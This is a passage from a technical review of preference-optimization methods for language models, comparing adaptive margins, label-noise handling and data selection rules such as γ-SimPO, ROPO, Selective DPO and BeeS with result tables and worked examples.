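| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 10 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 20 | 1.28 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.375 | 10 | 1.04 | 2.1 |

The gain is largest where the margins can vary most, which is some evidence that adaptation helps, but four models is a very small sample. On Mistral the margins could differ by at most 4%, so γ-SimPO was practically SimPO with a fixed margin. (The paper's plot shows Mistral margins from about 0.23 to 0.28, which these settings cannot produce.) The listed margin for γ-SimPO on Mistral was 0.15, while Sun and colleagues only searched from 0.3 to 1.0 for SimPO, so a better fixed margin might explain the gain on Mistral.

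A sweep over τ on Gemma suggests that mild adaptation works best. All three win rates rose as τ increased to 20, then fell at τ = 30. At τ = 1, the margins could have differed by a factor of 148.

### Flipped labels

Sun and colleagues also swapped a random 10% or 20% of the labels and trained Mistral again. The table also shows the results without swaps for comparison.

| Method | No swaps | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | Total loss |
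|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| SimPO, soft label | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| β-SimPO | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| γ-SimPO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |

γ-SimPO has the highest average at both noise levels, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it is robust to noise. But it also loses the most as the noise increases, and with 20% of labels swapped it leads β-SimPO by only 0.3 points. It started ahead and stayed slightly ahead, which is weaker than robustness. This is what the formula would lead one to expect, since γ-PO barely reduces the push from a wrong label. If the settings were the same as before, the experiment also used the model on which the margins hardly adapt.

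### β-DPO, which adapts one parameter per batch

An earlier method avoided separate values for each pair. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, adjusted DPO's β once per batch:

β = β₀ · [1 + α · (average gap in the batch − running average of gaps)].

The method raises β for batches with large reward gaps, which keeps the model closer to its reference, and lowers it for batches with small gaps, which allows larger updates. It also trains on only 80% of the pairs in each batch, sampled to favour those with gaps near the running average. On HH-RLHF, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 51.5% to 57.1%, with GPT-4 as judge.

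Wu and colleagues also tried a separate β for each pair. On a dataset where 40% of the pairs had an easily distinguished rejected response, plain DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch version 34.9%, and the per-pair version 16.8%. The per-pair version also widened the spread of reward gaps, which they attribute to extreme values of β that made some pairs' updates far too large or too small.

### APLOT, which gives similar responses larger margins

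In *APLOT* (EMNLP 2025), Li, Feng and colleagues train reward models with margins set in the opposite direction. Their method aims to give the largest margin to pairs whose responses are similar in meaning and have a small reward gap. They argue that a plain reward model overfits the easy pairs and separates similar responses too little.

APLOT compares every chosen response in a batch with every rejected response, including those for other prompts. Each comparison has a cost:

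cost = ½ · similarity + ½ · [1 − σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)].

The similarity is the cosine similarity of the reward model's internal representations, and equal weights worked best in tests. The method then matches the chosen responses with the rejected ones using optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to move one distribution onto another. A small added term spreads the matches out. A pair's margin is the total cost of its chosen response's matches, each weighted by how much the transport plan assigns to it.

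A side effect of this works against the aim. Suppose a batch has two pairs. The responses in the first pair score 1.0 and 0.8 and have a similarity of 0.9. The responses in the second pair score 3.0 and 0 and have a similarity of 0.6. Responses to different prompts have a similarity of 0.1.

| | Rejected response 1 | Rejected response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response 1 | 0.675 | 0.184 |
| Chosen response 2 | 0.100 | 0.324 |

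The lowest-cost plan matches each chosen response with the other prompt's rejected response. With the paper's setting for the spreading term, only about 3% of each chosen response's weight goes to its own rejected response. The harder pair still gets the larger margin (0.20 versus 0.11), but mainly because its chosen response has a low score. The similarity within each pair hardly matters. Comparing scores across prompts is also questionable, because adding 5 to both scores for one prompt would change the costs but not the training loss.

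These margins assume that each chosen response's weights add up to one. As Li and colleagues define the weights, they add up to one divided by the batch size, so in a batch of 32 no margin could exceed about 0.03. A simpler variant in the paper adds up all the costs without weights, so its margins could reach 32. APLOT did better than this variant, but the comparison doesn't show that the transport plan was the reason, because the margins also differ so much in scale.

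The results are nevertheless good. The table gives accuracy on three test sets, first for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 pairs, then for an experiment with 20% label noise in 20,000 pairs from another dataset.

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Fixed margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
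| Plain loss, 20% noise | 71.5 | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| Fixed margin, 20% noise | 70.4 | 77.6 | 73.9 |
| APLOT, 20% noise | 71.8 | 81.8 | 74.9 |

Li and colleagues took the first experiment's baselines from an earlier paper, so differences in the training setup may account for part of the gain. With noise, APLOT's advantage over the plain loss is 8.9 points on HHH-Alignment but only 0.3 on Unified-Feedback. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with APLOT scored 92.1, against 91.8 for a plain reward model of the same size. Further training of an existing Skywork reward model with APLOT raised its score from 92.5 to 94.4, but the experiment had no control that received the same extra training with the plain loss.

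*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* later relaxes the requirement that the transport plan match everything, because matching everything forces the reward model to fit outliers.

### When large gaps deserve more trust

γ-PO treats a large gap as a sign that the label is reliable. APLOT treats it as a sign that the model has already learned the pair, and so does *AMaPO* (2025), which gives priority to misranked pairs and ignores the ones already learned. Rho's weights also amplify small-gap pairs. γ-PO's assumption is right if gaps differ mainly because some labels are wrong. The opposite assumption is right if the labels are mostly correct and gaps differ because the model finds some distinctions harder than others.

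The Fudan group's check with GPT-4 on HH-RLHF allows a rough comparison if we assume that GPT-4's labels are correct, that a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, and that the lowest, middle and highest groups have reward gaps of −2, 0 and 4, about the range in the training data.

| Gap | Labels GPT-4 agreed with | Push per pair, plain loss | Net push in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
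| −2 | 16.4% | 0.881 | −0.59 |
| 0 | 54.4% | 0.500 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 95.6% | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The near-ties still contribute slightly more than the large-gap pairs, from which the model has little left to learn. Nearly all the harm comes from strongly negative gaps. On such data, γ-PO correctly treats small gaps as less reliable, but its margins cannot go below zero, so it leaves the harmful push in place. AMaPO would strengthen that push because it prioritizes misranked pairs. If 95% of the labels at a gap of −2 were correct, however, the net push there would be 0.79, and those pairs would be by far the most useful.

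γ-PO's own experiments are closer to this second case. One reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to every prompt, so the labels follow a single consistent standard, and a small gap usually means that the language model has not learned that standard yet.

*FocalPO* (2025) tested both directions by multiplying the loss by either p^0.05, which favours correctly ranked pairs, or 1 − p, which favours misranked ones. Here p = σ(Δ) is the model's probability of the labelled preference. The first factor did better than DPO and the second did worse. But the second changes the weights much more, leaving 12% of the weight at a gap of 2, while the first leaves 90% at a gap of −2. The comparison therefore doesn't show which direction is better at equal strength.

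### The loop between a gap and its own margin

In γ-PO, a larger gap leads to a larger margin, which pushes the gap up further. In the batch of four, the push on the pair with a gap of 2 is 7% stronger than under a fixed margin, and the push on the misranked pair is 5% weaker. APLOT is designed to do the opposite, reducing the margin as the gap grows so that the extra push fades.

Sun and colleagues trained for a single pass, so the model saw each pair only once and the loop could run only through patterns that many pairs share. If early pairs teach the model to prefer answers with numbered steps, later pairs whose chosen response has numbered steps start with a larger gap. These pairs then get a larger margin and strengthen the preference a little more, whether or not the annotators wanted numbered steps.

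How fast the margin grows determines whether such a loop runs away. The push is σ(m − Δ), where m is the margin and Δ is the gap. If the margin always equaled the gap, the push would stay at 0.5 and the gap would grow without limit. If the margin were half the gap, the push would still fade as the gap grew, but at a gap of 6 it would be 0.047, about 19 times that of the plain loss.

γ-PO's margin rises more slowly than the gap within a batch, and it has a ceiling. With Qwen's settings, the plotted margins reach about 5, compared with a baseline of 3. For a pair at a gap of 10, this makes the push about seven times stronger, but it is still only 0.007. The fixed average also prevents all margins from growing together. If training raised every gap in the batch of four by 6, the margins would all return to between 0.98 and 1.01, because the model would already rank every pair comfortably.

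The KL penalty controls the remaining inequality between pairs, and a small τ weakens this control. In the per-pair version of β-DPO, which lacks such a control, β increases linearly with each pair's gap and has no upper limit. Under the published formula, β can also become negative for a pair whose gap is far below the average, which would reverse the label. Averaging over a batch of 64 reduces a pair's influence on its own β by a factor of 64.

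In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used another limit. Their margin also grows with the pair's own gap, but they first subtract the average gap and divide by the standard deviation. Doubling every gap therefore leaves the margins unchanged. They treat the margin as a constant when computing the gradient, so the model can't reduce its loss by shrinking the margin directly.

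## Difficulty measured by loss, and whether difficult pairs are errors

γ-PO and APLOT keep every pair and adjust its margin. Other methods use the loss to decide which pairs to discard. ROPO, from 2024, treats high-loss pairs as probable labelling errors. Selective DPO, from 2025, treats them mostly as correct pairs that are too difficult for the model. Both methods discard such pairs, so in practice the disagreement matters mainly for flipping, which helps only if the labels are wrong.

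### ROPO, which treats high loss as noise

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *ROPO* to remove wrong labels without relying on a stronger outside model, which would add computation and could itself be wrong in some domains. They give each of N pairs a weight between 0 and 1, fix the total weight at (1 − ρ) · N, and minimise the weighted loss over both the weights and the model. The weighted loss is lowest when the pairs with the lowest loss get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. In practice, ROPO alternates between training the model and dropping the fraction ρ of pairs with the highest loss, with ρ = 20% in the main experiments.

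ROPO also changes the loss, because plain DPO pushes hardest on exactly the pairs that contradict the model:

loss = 4α / (1 + α)² · [−log σ(Δ) + α · σ(−Δ)].

The first term in the brackets is the DPO loss, and α sets the weight of the added term. The upward push on the gap becomes

4α / (1 + α)² · σ(−Δ) · [1 + α · σ(Δ)].

The table gives its value for α = 14, the setting in the main experiments.

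| Gap | Push, plain loss | Push, ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.306 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.585 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.396 |

ROPO's push is strongest when the gap is just below zero and weakens in both directions. On the negative side it levels off at about 0.25, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's preference still has some influence until the filter removes it. The loss suppresses pairs whose labels contradict the model's preference, although Liang and colleagues describe it as suppressing pairs with high uncertainty. The model is most uncertain at a gap of zero, where the push is close to its maximum.

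The added term resists random errors because its average is a straight line in the model's probability, so its minimum lies at one end. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and chance then swaps 30% of the labels. A now wins 62% of the recorded comparisons, and the plain loss teaches the model a preference of 62%. For the added term, the best probability for A is 100% with or without the swaps, because A wins more than half of the comparisons in both cases.

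The drawback of this tolerance is that the added term, on its own, doesn't account for preference strength and turns both a 55% preference and a 95% preference into certainties. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly for this reason, noting that softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities.

Liang and colleagues also argue that the added term separates wrong labels from right ones better than the DPO loss does. For any given model, though, both terms fall as the gap rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order. Any improvement in detection has to come from the model that the new loss produces. The researchers did find an improvement when they trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries with some labels deliberately swapped. Swapped labels made up 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss under ROPO, and about 34% under DPO. The experiments swapped either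 20% or 40% of the labels, so DPO's figure is close to what random selection would give. Two in five of the pairs discarded under ROPO still had their original label.

Dropping a pair also loses its prompt, so ROPO has the model write three new responses to each dropped prompt and pairs each of them with both of the original responses. It always labels the original as better, and for each prompt it adds only the new pair with the lowest loss. This keeps the prompt in the data, but usually in a comparison that the model already gets right.

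The table shows win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4 as judge. The baseline is an older OpenAI model for models trained on UltraFeedback, and the dataset's chosen summaries for models trained on Reddit summaries.

| Data and model | DPO, no swaps | DPO, 40% swapped | ROPO, no swaps | ROPO, 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 90.6 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | 60.5 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
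| Reddit summaries, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Reddit summaries, Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

ROPO's performance drops much less than DPO's as label errors increase. ROPO also leads by 16 and 22 points on Reddit summaries with no added errors, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original labels already contain many errors. Longer training accounts for some of the lead. With 20% of the labels swapped, Mistral's win rate after one pass was already 12 points higher under ROPO than under DPO (68.8% against 56.8%). After three passes, it had risen to 77.8% under ROPO and fallen to 48.6% under DPO.

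For Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels swapped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Dropping high-loss pairs then raised it to 88.1%, and adding new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The loss contributed about twice as much as filtering in these runs, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component.

The experimenters chose the swapped pairs at random, so the added errors were unrelated to difficulty. High loss is a more reliable sign of an error in such data than in ordinary annotation, where people make most of their mistakes on pairs that are also hard for the model.

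### Selective DPO, which treats high loss as difficulty

Gao and colleagues first ask whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They define a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which its implicit reward gap stays above 0.4, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry probability of about 60%. They compute it only for held-out pairs, so it can't depend on when a pair appears in training.

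They tracked 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback over 40 training runs, training each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten subsets of the training data. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs.

Finding the learned step takes a lot of compute because it requires scoring every pair after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore use a measure that takes less compute, the validation loss, which is −log σ(Δ) under a model that has not trained on the pair. A pair's difficulty is its average validation loss under the three of the six half-data models that did not train on it. The rank correlation between this measure and the learned step was 0.92 to 0.93 for all four models, where 1 would mean an identical order.

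The correlation justifies using the measure that takes less compute, but it isn't independent evidence of what difficulty is, because both measures come from the same implicit gap. The stable order doesn't settle what difficulty is either. A pair with a swapped label contradicts what all 40 runs learn from the rest of the data, so it would come late in every run, as would a correctly labeled pair that is too hard for any model of this size.

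### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues then trained four models on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a curated set of about 7,000 pairs. They compared training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. When training ran from easy to difficult, performance rose and then dropped once it reached the difficult pairs. Training on the easy pairs alone worked about equally well whether they were shuffled or sorted, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the order.

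Selective DPO applies this by training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order from easy to difficult. The table compares it with plain DPO.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
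| MT-Bench | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

These gains are much larger than those from most of the adaptive margins and soft labels. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from tuning, because Gao and colleagues chose 50% after experiments on the same 805 prompts, though with a different judge. The DPO scores also come from an earlier paper. Neither explains the large gains on Arena-Hard very well.

Dropping pairs from UltraFeedback had less encouraging results in an independent benchmark. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One of them, following the Fudan group, trains eight reward models on a dataset and drops the pairs with the lowest average gap. Yeh and Li then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the remaining pairs and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The mean score was 4.11 without cleaning, and 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73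 after dropping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs. The results were more favourable with GPT-4o as judge. It rated the new responses at least as good as the uncleaned model's in 58–68% of comparisons, although that figure counts ties as successes. This method uses reward models to score the same pairs they were trained on, so the result doesn't directly contradict Selective DPO, but it does show that discarding pairs with low gaps doesn't reliably improve the trained model by itself.

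### Longer answers and weaker mathematics

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers, and the AlpacaEval scores reflect this. The length correction raises plain DPO's score and lowers Selective DPO's. About 70% of the uncorrected gain remains after the correction on both models, so length explains part of the improvement but not most of it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the tendency toward longer responses to a possible bias in the data. If the reference models learn to favour longer responses, pairs in which the shorter response won get a high loss, and dropping them removes the examples that train the model to be brief. They didn't test this, and the lengths they measured overlap heavily between easy and difficult pairs.

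The cost on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems, is more striking.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40.7 | 81.4 | 50.6 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 30.4 | 82.8 | 54.8 | 44.4 |
| Selective DPO, easiest 50% | 14.5 | 80.4 | 48.8 | 43.7 |
| Selective DPO, easiest 60% | 28.6 | – | – | – |

Mistral's GSM8K score falls to less than half of what plain DPO gives. Gao and colleagues offer two reasons. Maths questions are often among the difficult pairs, so dropping those pairs removes much of the maths training data. GSM8K also requires the answer in a fixed format, and Mistral often gave the right number in a conversational reply that didn't count as correct.

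Keeping 60% of the data brought the score back to 28.6. Mistral seems unlikely to have lost half its arithmetic ability and regained it from an extra tenth of the pairs, so the format probably explains much of the drop. The 60% version averaged 62.1 over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 60.5 for plain DPO and 58.4 for the 50% version. A cut-off that works well for chat prompts can therefore be too strict for other abilities.

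Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models avoid the problem, and Gemma does lose less than a point relative to DPO. But Llama, with 8 billion parameters, loses six points, more than the slightly smaller Qwen.

### Tests of what the difficult pairs are

To test whether the difficult pairs are mislabelled, Gao and colleagues sorted Argilla-7k by validation loss, flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, and trained Mistral on the result. Performance dropped on the flipped pairs too. They concluded that label noise is not the primary cause of the harm.

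Two further tests changed how the model trains on these pairs. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch didn't help. It should have helped if difficult pairs differ in kind from easy ones and the sudden switch to them made the model forget what it had learned. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither removed nor delayed the drop.

Flipping UltraFeedback labels according to an outside reward model, ArmoRM, rather than loss raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1 to 15.4 for Mistral and from 18.2 to 19.1 for Llama. The other AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores also rose by less than a point. Since every score rose, a few of the flips were probably right, but the gains are tiny compared with those from dropping half the data. There may be few errors to correct, or ArmoRM may miss them, because publicly available reward models have often been trained on UltraFeedback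 and may have learned its mistakes.

Gao and colleagues also compared the reward gaps that two outside judges, ArmoRM and GPT-4, assigned to easy, medium and difficult pairs. If most of the difficult pairs were mislabeled, their gaps should have been clearly negative. Negative gaps were somewhat larger for difficult pairs, but the three distributions overlapped so much that neither judge's gap could predict difficulty well. A large validation loss is therefore not just another measure of small or negative preference strength.

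The best evidence for the difficulty explanation remains the experiment on model size, in which the best share of Argilla-7k rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Each share is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs, so these numbers are approximate. Roughly a sixth of the pairs lie between the smallest and largest shares, and these pairs appear to hurt the smallest model and help the largest. Greater tolerance of wrong labels could explain why they don't harm the largest model, but not why they help it.

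Difficulty is only partly specific to the model, however. Pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for larger ones. A 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly worse when trained on a difficulty ordering from 3-billion-parameter reference models than when trained on its own ordering.

Gao and colleagues also published three pairs from each of three points in the ranking. In the easiest pairs, the chosen response is short and clear, while the rejected one is written in the voice of an excited child, full of giggling and bouncing. Around the 60% mark, near the point where Mistral's performance starts to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks are demanding. One task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, which the rejected response gets wrong. Another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino.

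The labels look wrong for the pairs ranked most difficult. One prompt asks only for punctuation, but the chosen response adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the rejected one just supplies the punctuation. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question. The rejected response answers "Yes," and the chosen response rambles in the same childish way as the rejected responses in the easiest pairs.

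Nine examples can't establish proportions, but they suggest that errors may be concentrated among the very hardest pairs, with correct but demanding pairs just below them. Gao and colleagues also found that difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback than in Argilla-7k, which they connect with known labelling errors in UltraFeedback. Their own results thus support a mixed account, in which both labelling errors and the model's limits contribute to the harm.

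### Why flipping helped in one study and failed in the other

Wang and colleagues trained better reward models after flipping the labels of the pairs with the lowest mean gaps, whereas Gao and colleagues found that flipping difficult pairs did not help. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Fudan group | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | HH-RLHF, labelled by crowd workers | Argilla-7k, curated for quality |
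| Estimator | Ten reward models, in-sample | Six DPO models, held-out |
| Share flipped | 10% in the full-data runs | 40% |
| What they trained | Reward models, then language models by reinforcement learning | Language models by DPO |
| Main measure | Reward-model accuracy and win rates | Win rates on AlpacaEval prompts, with ArmoRM as judge |

The share of labels flipped probably matters most. Suppose we sort 100 pairs by difficulty and find wrong labels on 8 of the hardest 10, 6 of the next 30, and none of the other 60.

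| Action | Pairs left | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | 100 | 14 |
| Flip the hardest 10 | 100 | 8 |
| Flip the hardest 40 | 100 | 26 |
| Drop the hardest 10 | 90 | 6 |
| Drop the hardest 40 | 60 | 0 |

Here, with the same data and ranking, flipping 10% of the labels nearly halves the errors, while flipping 40% nearly doubles them. Both published results could therefore be correct, even for a single dataset. The failed 40% flip shows that the hardest 40% of pairs were not mostly mislabeled, but the hardest 5% still could have been.

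A 40% flip also reverses some labels that match the reference models' ranking, which are those with a positive gap. If the models rank 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, 15 of every 40 flipped pairs are of this kind. The 10% that the Fudan group flipped contained none, because about a quarter of its training pairs had a negative mean gap.

HH-RLHF also had more errors. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) scored it with eight existing reward models. All eight disagreed with the original label in 7% of the pairs, and five to seven disagreed with it in another 19%. Three people then reviewed a sample of 40 pairs from each group. Among the pairs where all eight models and most of the reviewers disagreed with the label, 64% were simply mislabelled. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, misleading or irrelevant, and the rest involved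 subjective questions or different standards. The sample is small, but it supports flipping little more than the labels that all eight models disagreed with, and not all of those were simple mistakes.

The type of estimate may have had a smaller effect. The pairs the Fudan group flipped still had negative gaps after the models trained on them. A high held-out loss is weaker evidence of a wrong label, because the model might have learned the pair if it had trained on it. Neither group scored the same pairs both ways, so the size of this effect is unknown.

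The two studies also use different measures. When the Fudan group split its validation set by mean gap, the reward models from different methods differed mainly on the ambiguous and apparently mislabelled pairs. A model trained on flipped labels is bound to behave differently on those pairs. The language models are easier to compare. Flipping gave the Fudan group a large gain on harmful prompts but none on helpfulness. AlpacaEval mostly tests helpfulness, so the two studies found much the same thing on that kind of prompt.

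Yeh and Li's cleaning benchmark is the closest there is to a controlled comparison of dropping and flipping, because it uses the same training procedure for both on four datasets. The table gives the mean score from the separate reward model, and scores can be compared only within a row. The first two cleaning columns use the Fudan-style ensemble with the best of four cut-offs between 10% and 40%, and the last two use a majority vote of six outside reward models.

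| Dataset | No cleaning | Ensemble, drop | Ensemble, flip | Outside vote, drop | Outside vote, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

On HH-RLHF, flipping by the ensemble did worse than leaving the labels alone, even though the Fudan group recommended flipping for this dataset and this kind of estimator. GPT-4o also judged flipping less favorably, with 52% wins or ties compared with 68% after dropping. On UltraFeedback the two were about equal, at 68% after dropping and 69% after flipping. So the choice of dataset cannot explain the whole conflict. Flipping by the outside vote worked almost as well as dropping on HH-RLHF, which is consistent with a dataset that has many real errors and a judge good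 enough to find them. On the other three datasets, flipping by the same vote did worse than no cleaning. The committee members and the scoring model are all reward models, so shared biases may inflate the outside vote's results, but they cannot explain the failures.

The training procedure may have made wrong flips more harmful here than in the Fudan experiments. Before DPO, Yeh and Li trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. A wrong flip therefore trained the model to imitate the worse response, and DPO then raised that response's probability relative to the better one. In the Fudan experiments, a wrong flip affected only the reward model, where thousands of other pairs could outweigh it.

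Yeh and Li also looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the outside vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any details about the products. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so the model would learn little from either ordering. Some other flagged pairs were labelled correctly. Dropping flagged pairs works tolerably in all of these cases, but flipping their labels helps only when the original label is wrong.

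Dropping a mixed group of difficult pairs is thus the safer choice, but it also discards the correct ones that a larger model could use. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that DPO does worse on pairs with small score gaps, but argues that these pairs are still informative if the model trains on them differently.

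## Four selection rules that disagree about large and small gaps

Selective DPO in effect drops the pairs with the smallest or most negative implicit reward gaps. Four papers from February 2025 to February 2026 also use gaps to decide how to train on each pair, and all four report gains even though their rules conflict. BeeS keeps pairs with large gaps, while another method keeps those with the smallest. A third compares two kinds of gap, and MixDPO keeps every pair but trains on small-gap pairs with a different loss.

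### The rules and five invented pairs

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced BeeS, which combines an outside gap, computed by a separate reward model, with an implicit gap from a small DPO-trained model. It limits each gap m to the range from L to U, then turns it into a rough probability that the label is correct:

p = (m − L) / (U − L).

L is −2, and U lies near the top of the dataset's gaps. For two sources, the combined score is

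p₁ · p₂ / [p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest scores. A gap of −2 or less from one source normally gives a score of zero, however large the other gap is. The formula treats the sources as independent, and its probabilities are not calibrated. With U = 6, two gaps of zero give a score of 0.10, where the Bradley–Terry model would give 0.50. This is harmless in a ranking, but the scale of the gaps matters. BeeS computes the implicit gap without β, so at β = 0.1 a gap of −2 corresponds to a DPO gap of only −0.2, or a 45% chance that the label is right. The small model can therefore exclude a pair even when it only slightly favours the opposite label.

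Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, keep the pairs with the highest alignment potential:

alignment potential = |outside gap| − |implicit gap|.

In the DPO derivation, the implicit gap of a fully trained model equals the true reward gap, so the difference between the two gaps should measure how much the model has left to learn from a pair. Taking absolute values is meant to guard against labelling errors. In one example, the task was to find what Zulu soldiers were called in a passage, or reply "No answer" if the passage didn't include it. The passage didn't include it, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than "No answer", while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for "No answer". Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average score calculated that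 way. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

Huang and colleagues ran a slightly different version. DPO's implicit gaps are all zero before training, so they used the difference in average log-probability per token instead. They also divided each gap by its standard deviation and gave the second term an adjustable weight.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep a pair if

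implicit gap ≤ τ,

and set τ so that 10% of the pairs qualify.

MixDPO, the method from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, uses the difference between the ratings that a language model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. Its loss is

−log σ(Δ) if the rating gap is at least 0.5, and −(1/T) · log π(chosen) otherwise,

where T is the number of tokens in the chosen response. The second loss is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. MixDPO first runs DPO from the largest rating gap to the smallest, then fine-tunes on the remaining pairs.

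The table applies all four rules to five invented pairs. It assumes that the first three rules each keep two pairs, that they share the same implicit gaps, that both kinds of gap are on one scale, and that U = 6.

| Pair | Rating gap | Outside gap | Implicit gap | BeeS score | Alignment potential | Smallest implicit gap | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.98, keep | 0 | drop | DPO |
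| B | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 4.5, keep | drop | DPO |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.8, keep | keep | SFT |
| D | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | keep | DPO |
| E | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.85, keep | −2 | drop | DPO |

BeeS keeps A and E, and the other two filters keep neither. A has a clear label that the model has already learned, so it is ideal under BeeS and useless under alignment potential. D is the most contentious pair because the reward model ranks the two responses as the label does, while the small language model ranks them the other way. BeeS and alignment potential leave D out, but Qi and colleagues' rule picks it first. MixDPO trains on D with ordinary DPO because the rating gap does not measure the small language model's disagreement with the label.

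Qi and colleagues justify selecting pairs with small gaps by saying that the DPO gradient is largest at a gap of zero. That is true only among gaps of zero or more, since the gradient is even larger for negative gaps. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable because they indicate an inverted preference, but their rule ranks pairs by signed gap and so selects the most negative first. If more than 10% of a dataset's gaps are negative, the rule selects only pairs with negative gaps. This is quite possible, since *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in popular datasets a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. Those gaps come from an outside reward model, though, and the share could be different for implicit gaps.

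### Outside and implicit gaps barely agree

Deng and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap. They took the outside gaps from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and the implicit gaps from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that they tuned with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. The correlation was weak on all four datasets they plotted. Among pairs with a large positive gap of one kind, the other gap varied widely and was sometimes strongly negative.

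By contrast, implicit gaps from the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 correlated strongly. A small model can therefore score a dataset in place of a larger one, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The agreement doesn't show that either model is right, since two models of one family may well share their errors.

Outside reward models can also score the same pair differently. Deng and colleagues took the pairs with the largest gap among several responses under one reward model and rescored them with a second model that did about equally well on RewardBench. Many of these pairs were ambiguous under the second model.

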